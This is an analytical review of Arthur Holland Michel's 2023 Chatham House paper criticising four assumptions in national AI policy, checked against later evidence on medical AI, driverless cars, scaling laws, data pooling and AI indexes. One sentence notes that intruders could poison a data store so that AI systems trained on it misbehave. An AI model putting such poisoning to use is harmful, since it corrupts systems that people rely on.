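# Arthur Holland Michel's "Recalibrating Assumptions on AI" (Chatham House, 2023)

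## The paper, its method and its reception

*Recalibrating assumptions on AI* is a research paper about government policy on artificial intelligence (AI). Its author, Arthur Holland Michel, writes on emerging technologies. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published the paper on 12 April 2023. Holland Michel argues that governments have based their AI policies on four weakly supported claims: that AI is intelligent, that more data makes better AI, that AI development is a race between states, and that AI itself can be ethical.

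Holland Michel studied drones and surveillance before turning to AI. He co-directed the Center for the Study of the Drone at Bard College in New York State, worked as a researcher for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, and wrote *Eyes in the Sky* (2019), a book on the rise of aerial surveillance. When the paper came out, he was a senior fellow at the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, an American institute. The views in the paper are his own; Chatham House takes no positions as an institution.

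Much of his material consists of national AI strategies, which are government documents that set out how a state will develop, use and regulate AI. Canada released what most observers regard as the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed within the year. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. Holland Michel wrote as governments were starting to turn such plans into binding rules, and he gives that as his reason for examining their premises.

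"Recalibrating Assumptions on AI" describes the policy thinking of the years before ChatGPT. Chatham House hosted a virtual roundtable of experts for the project on 2 March 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, bringing large language models (AI systems that learn from vast amounts of text to produce and process language) to a mass public, and the paper followed four and a half months later. Holland Michel mentions ChatGPT and cites sources from as late as February 2023, but his experts met before its release, and the national strategies in his chapter on intelligence date from 2018 to 2022. Most major economies have since updated their strategies or begun to, and Faveri and Bhasin find that the newer plans give more weight to safety, computing power and national control of data.

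### Four assumptions and one thesis

Holland Michel states each assumption in his own words and sets against it a rival claim, which he calls a counterpoint.

| Assumption | Counterpoint |
|---|---|
| AI has unlimited potential to do any task that ordinarily takes human intelligence, oversight or judgment. | Present systems imitate narrow parts of human intelligence in narrow tasks, and may stay useless for some purposes for many years. |
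| Data is a main driver of AI, so a state that wants more AI capacity should collect, pool and share as much relevant data as it can. | Some uses of AI may gain nothing from this, and collecting or sharing data carries risks that can exceed the gains. |
| To succeed in international competition, a state must develop and deploy AI faster and more widely than its rivals and peers. | Racing may get in the way of adopting AI for the common good. |
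| Engineers can encode ethical principles into AI. | Ethical AI takes far more than technical fixes, and may require reform of organisations and of society. |

According to Holland Michel, the four assumptions came to dominate in the same way. People in policy circles repeat them so often that an outsider would think a great deal of evidence supported them, and those who hold them stop engaging with contrary findings. He thinks any assumption can become dogma this way if its holders do not keep it open to good-faith challenge.

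He also thinks that repeating the dominant claims serves a narrow and powerful set of interests, chiefly in the Global North (the world's richer countries) and in a technology sector where most of the workforce is male. The claims leave little room for people who start from equality or sustainability, or who would look for a remedy outside technology. They also neglect the people whom AI is most likely to harm. He observes that authorities tend to try out unproven systems on groups with little political power, and cites early experiments in welfare-fraud detection, predictive policing and the surveillance of public housing. The further an assumption is from the facts and people it supposedly represents, the greater the risk that a policy based on it does damage.

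The thesis combines several claims, and some could be true without the others. For example, a belief may be true even though it serves technology companies, or false but harmless because no decision depends on it. To establish the whole thesis, Holland Michel would have to show, for each assumption, that governments widely hold it, that the evidence is against it, that it favours some groups over others, and that policies have done harm because of it.

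Holland Michel's criticism of the assumptions also changes in strength as the paper goes on. In the abstract he writes that they have become entrenched despite a "lack of evidence to support them". In the summary he makes the more serious charge that they misrepresent a growing body of evidence. Yet he tells policymakers to flag assumptions without "firm, unequivocal evidence", a standard that hardly any forecast about a young technology meets. Policymakers would also have to flag the forecasts in his own counterpoints.

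Holland Michel includes a passage of disclaimers so that readers don't mistake his argument for hostility to AI. States have every right to pursue the benefits of new algorithmic systems within the law. Optimism and a competitive spirit may drive technical progress, though he thinks they are a poor basis for safety-critical regulation. A society may also decide to accept some risk in return for AI's potential benefits, so long as the people most exposed to the risk agree.

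Holland Michel accepts that policy for a new technology has to rest on assumptions. One he finds useful is the common premise that all AI systems are liable to bias against certain groups. He grants that it has exceptions, but it keeps officials from forgetting about bias. Even this assumption would become harmful if the people who held it refused to look at contrary evidence.

The example shows that accuracy is not his only test. He accepts an assumption with known exceptions when acting on it is safe, because he thinks caution may often do far less harm than optimism that later proves mistaken. Someone who believes that delaying medical AI leads to deaths could reject that judgment without disputing any fact in the paper.

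### The method

Holland Michel describes his method in two sentences, saying that he reviewed national AI strategies, policy documents, bills, technical literature and critical commentary, and took input from the roundtable. He gives no rule for choosing the documents, no scheme for coding them and no count of how many contain each assumption. He says he chose the four assumptions because they had gone particularly unchallenged in policy documents and because they show how real harm can follow from policy that shuts out other views. Since he chose them partly to illustrate harm, they cannot be used to estimate how often policy assumptions cause it.

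The roundtable is harder still to assess because it took place under the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who attended. Readers therefore cannot tell which points came from the meeting, or whether the people Holland Michel wants to bring into the debate took part. Anonymous reviewers also commented in detail on the draft.

Most of the paper's evidence is in its footnotes. In the chapter on intelligence alone, they cite official documents from at least a dozen states, including Finland, India, Poland, Russia, Singapore and Türkiye. These documents support some of Holland Michel's claims better than others. Singapore's government comes close to the first assumption when it writes that AI has "applicability in any field". But Holland Michel also reports that some governments assume, as a matter of policy, that machine intelligence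 will keep growing until it reaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most mental tasks. The British passage he cites commits the government only to "take seriously the possibility" of AGI, which is different from assuming that it will arrive. The Finnish strategy supports his claim only in part. Its drafters expect progress to lead "inevitably" to more humanlike systems, but write only that AI "may" reach human performance in 20 to 50 years.

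Faveri and Bhasin took the opposite approach, starting from a list of 205 countries, including non-members of the UN, and looking for a strategy in each. They counted only documents that dealt strictly with AI and covered the whole country, which excluded general digital strategies and plans for a single sector. They found strategies in 95 countries, then dropped those whose documents were not public or not in English. Where a government had updated its strategy, they kept every version. This left 74 national documents, to which they added three regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region.

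They then read the documents for recurring goals, approaches and principles, compiled these into a codebook, and reread the documents using it. For each code, they marked in a spreadsheet whether it was present or absent and copied in the supporting passage. Support for national AI research appeared in 71 of the 74 documents, ethical use of AI in 68, building national capacity in 61 and becoming an AI leader in 59. Human rights appeared as a goal in 23. Fewer than 30 documents encouraged public consultation, which lends some support to Holland Michel's complaint about whose views are heard.

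Nobody could extract such figures from his paper. His examples show that a claim occurs in official documents and what it looks like there, but they can't establish that it is common, because he doesn't say how many of the documents he read lacked it.

The counts have weaknesses too. Faveri and Bhasin left out 11 strategies because of their language, which matters when the complaint is partly about unheard voices, and they mention no check on whether a second reader would assign the same codes. More important here, they did not set out to measure Holland Michel's four assumptions. A government that wants ethical *use* of AI may well agree with him that ethics depends on people and institutions, and a government can hope to lead in AI without thinking of it as a race. To test his claim directly, a coder would have to look for statements such as "software can embody ethical principles" and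 judge whether any policy in the document depends on them. Even a perfect count would not show whether such statements are true.

Some smaller reviews come nearer to the assumptions themselves. Tjondronegoro (2024), in *Strategic AI Governance*, compared the strategies of 14 leading nations, all but one of which had placed in the top ten of at least two out of five AI rankings, and found that every one of them treats data as equal in importance to AI. The same review summarises earlier work:

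- Bareis read 14 policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany, and found that all four governments present AI as inevitable and massively disruptive, with international competition as a rhetorical device.
- Fatima and colleagues read 34 national plans and found data to be a key theme, as a critical ingredient of AI systems.
- Radu read 12 strategies and found it hard to disentangle policy in the public interest from the pursuit of market dominance.

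The British International Studies Association (BISA) describes a comparison of 81 official documents from the United States, China and the EU, which appeared between 2016 and mid-2023. The comparison shows in detail how these three powers talk about AI, but it covers no one else. The other small samples are also weighted towards rich and powerful states. Together, the reviews make it likely that leading governments shared much of the outlook Holland Michel describes, especially on data and competition. But his own method does not justify calling the pattern a "startling consistency".

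*Ethics and diversity in artificial intelligence policies, strategies and initiatives* (2022) reports a search through a large collection of AI documents and concludes that AI policy lacks a diversity of voices and largely excludes the priorities of the Global South. Of the documents in which none of the search terms or codes appeared, 66 per cent were policy papers and guidelines. This figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the argument needs the share of policy papers and guidelines in which none appeared. If policy papers and guidelines made up two thirds of the whole collection, we would expect a figure of about 66 per cent even if they omitted the terms no more often than other documents did.

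### The reception

In May 2023 Holland Michel made his case to general readers in *AI isn’t falling into the wrong hands*, an opinion article in The Independent that opens with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google. He writes that the AI policies of "dozens of countries, from China to Chile" rest on the same flawed assumptions. The number is possible, since 68 national strategies exist, but the Chatham House paper includes no count to support it.

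The article is blunter than the paper in other ways. In the paper, he allows exceptions to the rule that AI systems are prone to bias, but in The Independent he calls unbiased AI "pure fiction". He also suggests that technology executives who warn of superintelligent machines may stand to gain from the warning, because the remedy they propose is good AI, by which they mean their own. He raises this as a question worth asking and offers no evidence for it.

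Other notices were brief. The Carnegie Council (2023) announced its fellow's paper in one sentence on the day of publication. Smart Thinking, a British site that lists think-tank reports, posted the abstract with a one-line introduction, dated the same day. The Living Library, an online collection about innovation in governance, reprinted the abstract without comment.

The paper drew little public response. Searches for its title and DOI (10.55317/9781784135621) turn up no reviews, rebuttals or citations. Faveri and Bhasin, who survey earlier research on national strategies, do not cite it. Officials may have used the paper without leaving a public record, as often happens with the work of policy institutes.

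## Evidence from tests and use: AI's abilities and the value of data

Two of the four assumptions, that AI is intelligent and that more data makes it better, are partly matters of fact. For these, Holland Michel relies mostly on what happened when people tried to use AI outside the laboratory.

### Failures outside the laboratory

Holland Michel accepts that AI already worked well in web search, digital marketing, computer vision and some parts of finance. Computers had also beaten people at chess, Go and StarCraft, designed proteins and written passable school essays, but he argues that none of this proves AI will succeed in the physical world or in work where safety is at stake. He traces AI's failures to a common cause, which is that the systems cannot yet deal with ambiguity and anomalies as people do, grasp how concepts relate, or tell truth from falsehood.

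Holland Michel is right that success at games doesn't show that AI will succeed in hospitals or on roads. A game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of practice rounds without hurting anyone. Hospitals and roads don't offer those conditions. But he goes further in his counterpoint and calls AI "inherently limited" in its capacity to replicate human intelligence. That is a claim about what AI can ever do, and no list of failures up to 2023 could establish it. He also calls it undeniable that AI will someday succeed where it now struggles, which is hard to reconcile with an inherent limit.

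Holland Michel also overstates the assumption he attacks. The British passage on AGI shows that a government can prepare for the possibility of AGI without assuming that AI has "unlimited potential".

Holland Michel's main example is self-driving cars. After hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, companies had still not deployed them at scale, because the cars tended to fail in unfamiliar conditions. Uber gave up its self-driving division in 2020.

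IBM's Watson is the closest match to his argument about games. The computer won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and four years later IBM founded Watson Health to improve, among other things, how doctors prescribe treatments for cancer and diabetes (Cordon and Kaboli, 2022, *IBM's stalled ambitions with Watson show AI isn't elementary*). According to Quartz, IBM spent more than a decade and billions of dollars on the project before in effect selling it for parts to a private equity firm. This is weak evidence about the technology, however, because companies also fail when they promise too much, and the sale doesn't show how often Watson's advice was wrong.

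The evidence on sepsis, a severe and often fatal reaction to infection, is much better. In 2018 the American company Epic Systems released a program that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked its scores against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of their 38,455 hospital stays. According to a summary by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, the program missed 1,709 of these cases (67 per cent) and raised alerts for 18 per cent of patients. On those figures, roughly seven alerts in eight were false.

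Researchers usually grade such programs by the "area under the curve" (AUC), the probability that the program gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect program would score 1. Epic had reported AUCs between about 0.77 and 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that results elsewhere ranged from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83, so the same product's performance could vary greatly between hospitals.

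Holland Michel's last medical case concerns COVID-19. In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020) searched for every paper from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that described a new system for diagnosing the disease, or predicting its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans. They found 2,212 papers, judged 415 relevant from their titles and abstracts, and kept 61 after checking the quality of the documentation. None of the 61 described a system fit for potential clinical use. They found a high risk of bias in 54, and 47 reported tests only on data from the same source as the training data.

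Several teams made the basic mistake of using children as the comparison group for patients with COVID-19, so a system could score well by learning to tell children from adults. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* reports that DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that recent systems did rely on confounding features of the images instead of signs of disease, and failed in new hospitals.

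Holland Michel suggests that when failures follow consistent patterns, AI's "growing pains" may turn out to be inherent limitations. The COVID-19 review doesn't support that reading. Roberts and colleagues blame poor data and poor methods in rushed research, and they expect their recommendations to solve the problems. Failures can therefore follow a consistent pattern and still have a cause that people know how to fix.

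### What AI could do by late 2026

The claim about cars was accurate in 2023 and is now out of date. *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) reports that Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its driverless taxi service in 14 cities by September 2026. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports that the service provided 500,000 paid rides a week in March 2026, up from 250,000 the previous April. In November, a company spokesperson still gave the figure as "over half a million", according to FutureSearch.

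Using the California regulator's own counts, Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, or about 357,000 a week. The cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, which is more a problem for the business than for the technology. Over 127 million miles, Waymo (2026) counted 90 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than with human drivers. By September its cars had driven 270 million miles, according to Waymo's safety update (2026).

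General-purpose models have moved even further. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), it reports that this length was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, mostly on software tasks.

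The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the mathematician Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

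Holland Michel's description of AI as imitating "narrow facets of human intelligence in certain narrow tasks" no longer fits. He did allow for this change, writing that AI had progressed in unpredictable booms and slumps and that, if the current boom was still young, breakthroughs "could be right around the corner", as they turned out to be. But he gave equal space to the opposite possibility, and included only the pessimistic one in his counterpoint, where he wrote that AI "could continue to be ineffectual for certain applications for many years". That will always be true of some application, so it does little to help a government plan.

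His point about the gap between tests and use has held up better. Waymo drove its cars on public roads rather than inferring from success at games that they were safe, and it still opens the service one area at a time. The gap is easy to measure in medicine, because Epic replaced its sepsis program in 2022 with a version that each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the new version across 227,091 patient encounters in four American health systems. It did better than the old program at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old program on the same patients.

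The sepsis program's performance also varied widely between sites. To catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, one hospital had to set the alert threshold at a score of 14 and another hospital system at 37, so a threshold copied from elsewhere could fail badly. With thresholds set to catch that share of cases, only 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began within the next 12 hours. The study was not designed to test whether the program saves lives.

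Holland Michel uses these different kinds of system as evidence about a single thing called AI. Epic's original predictor was a form of logistic regression, a statistical formula that weighs a patient's measurements and adds them up. Its failure in Michigan is almost no evidence of what a large language model can do, and a proof in geometry is equally weak evidence about sepsis alerts. Holland Michel does propose a remedy, which is to ask of any claim what type of AI it concerns, who built it, whether they built it for this purpose and whether anyone is using it yet. He cites the Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown Law, which stopped using the term and now describes each product and its maker.

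### What follows for public money

Holland Michel thinks the belief that AI will do everything matters because governments spend money based on it. He finds several strategies that treat the spread of AI as a goal in itself. Ireland's strategy aims to "drive AI adoption in the private and public sectors", and Poland's proposes requiring AI-based solutions in other publicly funded investments. He reasons that if two projects compete for funds, the one that includes AI will win.

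Many of the economic hopes for AI go back to a 2017 forecast by the consultancy PwC that AI would make world output up to 14 per cent higher in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. The United Arab Emirates used it to calculate its own expected gain, and an Australian government paper appears to have used it to argue that the country must adopt AI to keep up. Holland Michel counters with surveys in which many companies had seen no substantial gain from AI and many models never reached deployment. He worries most about poor countries, which might divert money needed for sanitation, clean energy or public health to risky AI.

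The surveys date from 2020 to 2022 and are poor evidence about today's systems. A government that took them as a reason to wait may have lost out. But the argument about priorities doesn't depend on them. Holland Michel points out that an AI system for better healthcare is unlikely to benefit everyone in a country that does not register all its births. A more capable system would have the same problem.

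Holland Michel discussed hype again in late 2023, in a Carnegie Council podcast with Will Knight, who covers AI for *Wired*. He said people had been calling the pace of technology unprecedented for as long as either of them had reported on it, and called talk of AGI and superintelligence "a major distraction". Knight was less sure, though he suspected that human-level AI would take more than scale and warned against extrapolating from recent progress. He admitted that the previous year had astonished people in the field, because increasing the data and computing power had produced abilities that nobody had known how to build.

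### When more data helps

Knight's remark is directly relevant to the second assumption. Holland Michel argues that collecting data is cheap and easy compared with turning it into an advantage. Yet many governments plan national stores of data to make their countries better at AI, and one AI index grades states on data availability.

He gives several reasons. Developers must curate the data by finding and removing errors, which is hard work. The data must also suit the purpose. For example, a system that sorts patients by urgency has to be trained on data from people who resemble those it will assess. Data that suits the purpose today may not suit it later, because the world changes. Engineers call this distribution shift. The system receives inputs whose statistical properties differ from those of its training data, and its accuracy drops, often without warning.

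His example of poor fit comes from *Generalization of Machine Learning Approaches to Identify Notifiable Conditions* (Dexter, Grannis and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained models to detect syphilis, salmonella and histoplasmosis, a fungal infection, in free-text laboratory reports from a network that pools health records across an American state. The models were quite accurate at first, but did poorly on reports from laboratory systems that had been kept out of the training data. This was partly because each laboratory system used a different report format.

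Dexter and colleagues compared places, not dates, so their study illustrates poor fit but does not show accuracy decaying over time. It shows that developers must check the fit, but it does not establish Holland Michel's claim about medical triage and diagnosis, that a system "could not be trained on data from hospitals in another country". The study can even be used to argue for pooling data, because reports from more laboratories, or a common format for them, might have fixed the fault. The researchers could discover it only because the state network had brought many laboratories' records together.

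The COVID-19 review also shows both the value of more data and a risk of pooling it. Of the 32 diagnostic systems whose training data Roberts and colleagues could count, 19 had fewer than 2,000 examples, and more good data would have helped them. But one team tested its system on a public collection without knowing that the two datasets it had used for training had been pooled into that collection.

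For large language models there is a formula for what more data buys, which Holland Michel does not discuss. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted this equation to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. Lower is better.
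- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.
- D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text.
- A and B are constants that set the size of the two terms.
- α and β are constants that set how fast each term shrinks as N or D grows.

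Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at 0.28, so doubling the data cuts the last term by about 18 per cent (2^−0.28 ≈ 0.82). Halving the term takes about twelve times as much data.

Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With their other estimates (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34), the equation gives it a loss of about 1.94, of which the data term makes up 0.16. Doubling the text would lower the data term to 0.13 and the whole loss to 1.91. That is a small improvement, but developers who made many such improvements, by increasing data and model size together, produced the abilities that surprised Knight's contacts. Chinchilla also outperformed a model four times its size that had learned from far less text. So for general language models, the assumption that data is a main driver of AI was well supported a year before "Recalibrating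 Assumptions on AI" came out.

The equation doesn't support the national data plans, because D counts tokens of general text and L measures prediction on more text of the same kind. A health ministry can't use it to work out what it would gain by merging hospital records to predict sepsis, where the next hospital may differ from all the others. Holland Michel is mostly concerned with states that pool data for particular uses, and his demand that data be curated and fit the use holds up there. He goes too far when he writes that for a sufficiently complex task all data are "garbage". All data simplify the world, as he says, but language models have learned to do very complex tasks from such data.

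More recent work suggests that the choice of data can matter as much as a large increase in its quantity. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 language models on ordinary web text, on synthetic text (written or rephrased by an AI system) and on mixtures of the two. Models trained on rephrased text alone learned no faster than those trained on web text. With large datasets, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than those trained on web text alone. If developers can also generate some of the data they need, governments have one less reason to collect it from citizens.

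### The risks of pooling data

Holland Michel thinks pooling data may do too much harm even where it helps. He calls the process datafication, which the scholars Ulises Mejias and Nick Couldry define as turning human life into data and drawing value from it. The features that make a dataset good for training AI, such as fine detail, labels and several types of information about each person, also make it bad for privacy, because they can be used to identify people even after their names are removed. A national store adds to the danger because officials or criminals would not have to gather the data from many places.

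One risk is that released data can't be taken back. Microsoft published MS-Celeb-1M, a dataset of millions of photographs of more than 100,000 "celebrities", many of whom were in fact journalists. It withdrew the dataset in 2019, after it emerged that companies that build surveillance technology had used it, including IBM, Panasonic, Hitachi, SenseTime and Megvii. Holland Michel calls such collections "runaway datasets" because copies keep circulating after the owner deletes the original. Since Microsoft had released the data to the public, the case is stronger evidence against plans for open national data than against closed data stores.

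However, closed data stores attract thieves. Holland Michel mentions identity theft and stalking, and adds that intruders could "poison" a dataset by altering it so that any AI system trained on it misbehaves. He describes no particular breach of a government store, but in 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

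His most original point is that data can outlast the rules that protect it. Many strategies promise strict privacy rules, but a later government can revoke any rule and keep the data. Changes to other laws can also make existing data harmful. For example, records that reveal that a woman sought an abortion become dangerous to her if abortion becomes a crime.

Events in the United States have since confirmed this. In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos*, which told agencies to share and consolidate unclassified records. The next month the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security agreed on a procedure for immigration authorities to obtain addresses from tax records. Many immigrants without legal status had filed tax returns for years, believing that the tax authority would keep their details confidential.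 Any store of personal data carries the same danger, whether or not it was collected to build AI.

The gains and risks also tend to fall on different people. Technology and finance companies have the computing power to profit from a national data store, while the people least able to protect themselves supply data that others can use against them. Holland Michel therefore asks governments to weigh each project's risks against its expected benefit and the chance that the AI will not work at all. He would choose a measure that needs no personal data if it would do about as much good.

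This is sensible advice, but he never works through a case with figures on both sides. His own examples, suicide prevention and welfare fraud detection, show why that is difficult. A government would need to know how many deaths or how much fraud the system would prevent, and it can seldom find out before collecting at least some of the data.

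## Evidence from policy documents and rankings: the race between states

Governments that build national data stores often do so to keep up with other governments. They are acting on the third assumption, that AI development is a race. Holland Michel draws his evidence here mainly from what governments have written about their own plans, and he argues in four steps:

1. National strategies promise a "first-mover advantage" to states that adopt AI early.
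2. More AI need not make a state stronger, or spread the benefits more fairly among its people.
3. Fear of rivals still becomes a reason to exempt projects from regulation and to write rules faster.
4. Talk of a race leaves little room to ask whether winning it would be good for everyone.

Holland Michel calls the race a "misguided metaphor" that does harm if governments take it too literally. He doesn't discuss whether anyone could stop the race, or what one state should do if the others carry on.

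### First-mover claims and lighter rules

For the first step, Holland Michel relies on a 2020 study by Dexe and Franke, which found that almost all of the eight Nordic strategy documents it reviewed referred to a first-mover advantage. Eight documents from one region can't show what governments in general believe. But the Nordic countries are not contenders for world power, so the idea had evidently spread well beyond the United States and China.

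Holland Michel doubts that states gain by releasing a technology before their competitors, though he accepts that companies do. Data, investment, skilled workers and permissive rules may give a country more AI, but this may not make the country stronger if the AI keeps failing at critical tasks.

That doubt was reasonable in 2023 and is weaker now. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find flaws in software and combine them into attacks. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the model helped Firefox's developers fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A state that got such a model first could attack its rivals' systems or repair its own. The historian Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the United States would have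 this advantage over China for at least six months. But a government gets this advantage by having the best model, and many of the strategies Holland Michel read aim instead at wide adoption, such as putting more AI into ministries. This does not affect his point about fairness, since a powerful model may still benefit only a few people.

The evidence that states are loosening rules to compete on AI is mixed. Saudi Arabia's strategy includes the goal of enacting "the most welcoming legislation" for AI. A French report proposed temporarily lifting some regulatory constraints to leave room for innovation. Holland Michel also quotes the EU's draft AI law, which would let member states authorise systems that had not passed the required assessment. His quotation leaves out the permitted reasons: public security, the protection of life and health, and the protection of industrial and commercial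 property. A competitor's progress is not among them, so this is a poor example of an exemption made because of a race.

More generally, policy documents don't establish what drives governments. The Saudi phrase may describe a plan to deregulate, or it may be meant to attract investors. To show that fear of rivals weakens regulation, we would need a case in which officials had a rule ready and held it back because of a rival.

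Ferguson describes one from May 2026, when President Trump was due to sign an executive order under which AI developers could submit advanced models for federal review before release. The scheme was voluntary, but Trump postponed the signing, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. On 2 June he signed a weaker version. Politico attributed the postponement to opposition from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, so China may not have been the only reason. Even so, the episode is better evidence for the third step than anything in "Recalibrating Assumptions on AI".

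Trump has since made the condition explicit. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026).

Some governments hope to avoid choosing between speed and safety by using regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out a product on a small scale, for a limited time, outside the existing rules. Russia, Türkiye, Poland and the EU have proposed them. Holland Michel considers them useful but warns that an AI system that works in one setting may fail in a slightly different one, so a successful trial doesn't show what will happen at scale. The sepsis program supports his warning, since its accuracy varied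 so much from one hospital to another. A failed trial is more informative, because a product that goes wrong under close supervision is unlikely to do better without it. Regulators could therefore use sandbox trials to reject products, but should be slower to use them to approve products.

### What the AI indexes measure

Many governments judge their place in the race by an AI index, a ranking of states by their supposed readiness or capacity for AI. Some have made a high rank an official goal. Poland wants to be in the top ten of the AI Readiness Index, and Israel wants to be one of the top five countries in AI. Stanford University presents its ranking tool as a way to see "who is leading the global AI race". Oxford Insights, a British consultancy that publishes a readiness index, admitted in 2019 that such rankings might create a race. The next two editions seem to omit this admission.

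Holland Michel's main objection is that nobody can observe "readiness" directly. The compilers have to use measurable proxies, which may or may not correlate with it, and decide how much weight to give each. He writes that Oxford Insights uses just ten indicators and weights them equally, so having an AI strategy counts as much as the national rate of internet use.

The number appears to be a mistake. The 2021 edition, which he cites, sorts about 40 indicators into ten dimensions. It averages the indicators within each dimension and then averages the dimensions, so an indicator counts for more if its dimension contains few others. The substance of his complaint stands, because the way the index groups its indicators still determines how much each one counts.

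A country's rank can depend heavily on how an index weights its indicators. In an invented example, Country A scores 100 for having an AI strategy and 40 for internet use, while Country B scores 0 for having no strategy and 90 for internet use.

| | Strategy | Internet use | Equal weights | Weights of 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 40 | 70 | 46 |
| Country B | 0 | 90 | 45 | 81 |

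With equal weights, A scores well above B. If the strategy counts for a tenth of the score and internet use for nine tenths, B leads by an even wider margin, though nothing has changed in either country. A leads only when the strategy's weight is above one third. A government could climb the equal-weight ranking by publishing a strategy document.

Other indicators combine very different things. A table of public spending on AI treats all spending alike, although more than 80 per cent of American spending in 2022 went to defence and security. A count of "AI players" may give a leading research university and a tiny start-up one point each.

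Some of the data are also unreliable. Stanford's ranking of AI skills and more than a dozen indicators in the Global AI Index, by the British publisher Tortoise Media, draw on LinkedIn, where users describe their own skills and some exaggerate. Exaggeration would distort a ranking only if it were more common in some places than others, and Holland Michel doesn't show that it is. His argument about coverage is stronger, because LinkedIn is used much less in some regions than in others, and counts of journal citations tend to under-represent scholars from the Global South. Both problems could lower the rankings of the same countries.

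He would rather ask whether a state can adopt AI in a way that serves the common good, and he suggests other things to look at:

- open and transparent institutions, and freedom for the press and civil society, without which nobody can hold the users of AI to account;
- the rule of law and economic equality, which he thinks AI projects need if their results are to be fair;
- education outside science and engineering, because automating critical decisions raises hard legal and philosophical questions.

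These are sensible candidates, but an index built on them would face many of the same objections. Press freedom and the rule of law are as hard to observe as readiness, and the best-known rankings of them come from organisations in Paris and Washington that rely heavily on questionnaires. Holland Michel also offers no evidence that countries with these strengths have had better results from AI. A researcher could test that by comparing how often AI projects fail or do harm in countries with strong and weak institutions.

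### How the race story spread in Washington

Holland Michel's last step is to claim that talk of a race crowds out doubts about the race itself. This is a claim about what people are able to discuss, and national strategies are poor evidence for it because they record only the conclusions of a discussion.

Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, grouped by theme the statements made at six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. Three beliefs recurred: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies are building technology that upholds the nation's values and interests. Leach calls the last "AI nationalism". A senior vice president of the chipmaker Nvidia, for example, asked senators to balance security and misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons feared that Chinese AI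 would reinforce the values of the Communist Party, and wanted AI that strengthens democracy.

The senators also tended to drop the doubts witnesses had expressed. Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI might one day help cure cancer but could not yet. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, later listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". He said of the proposal to pause AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen", and compared the industry to a gold rush.

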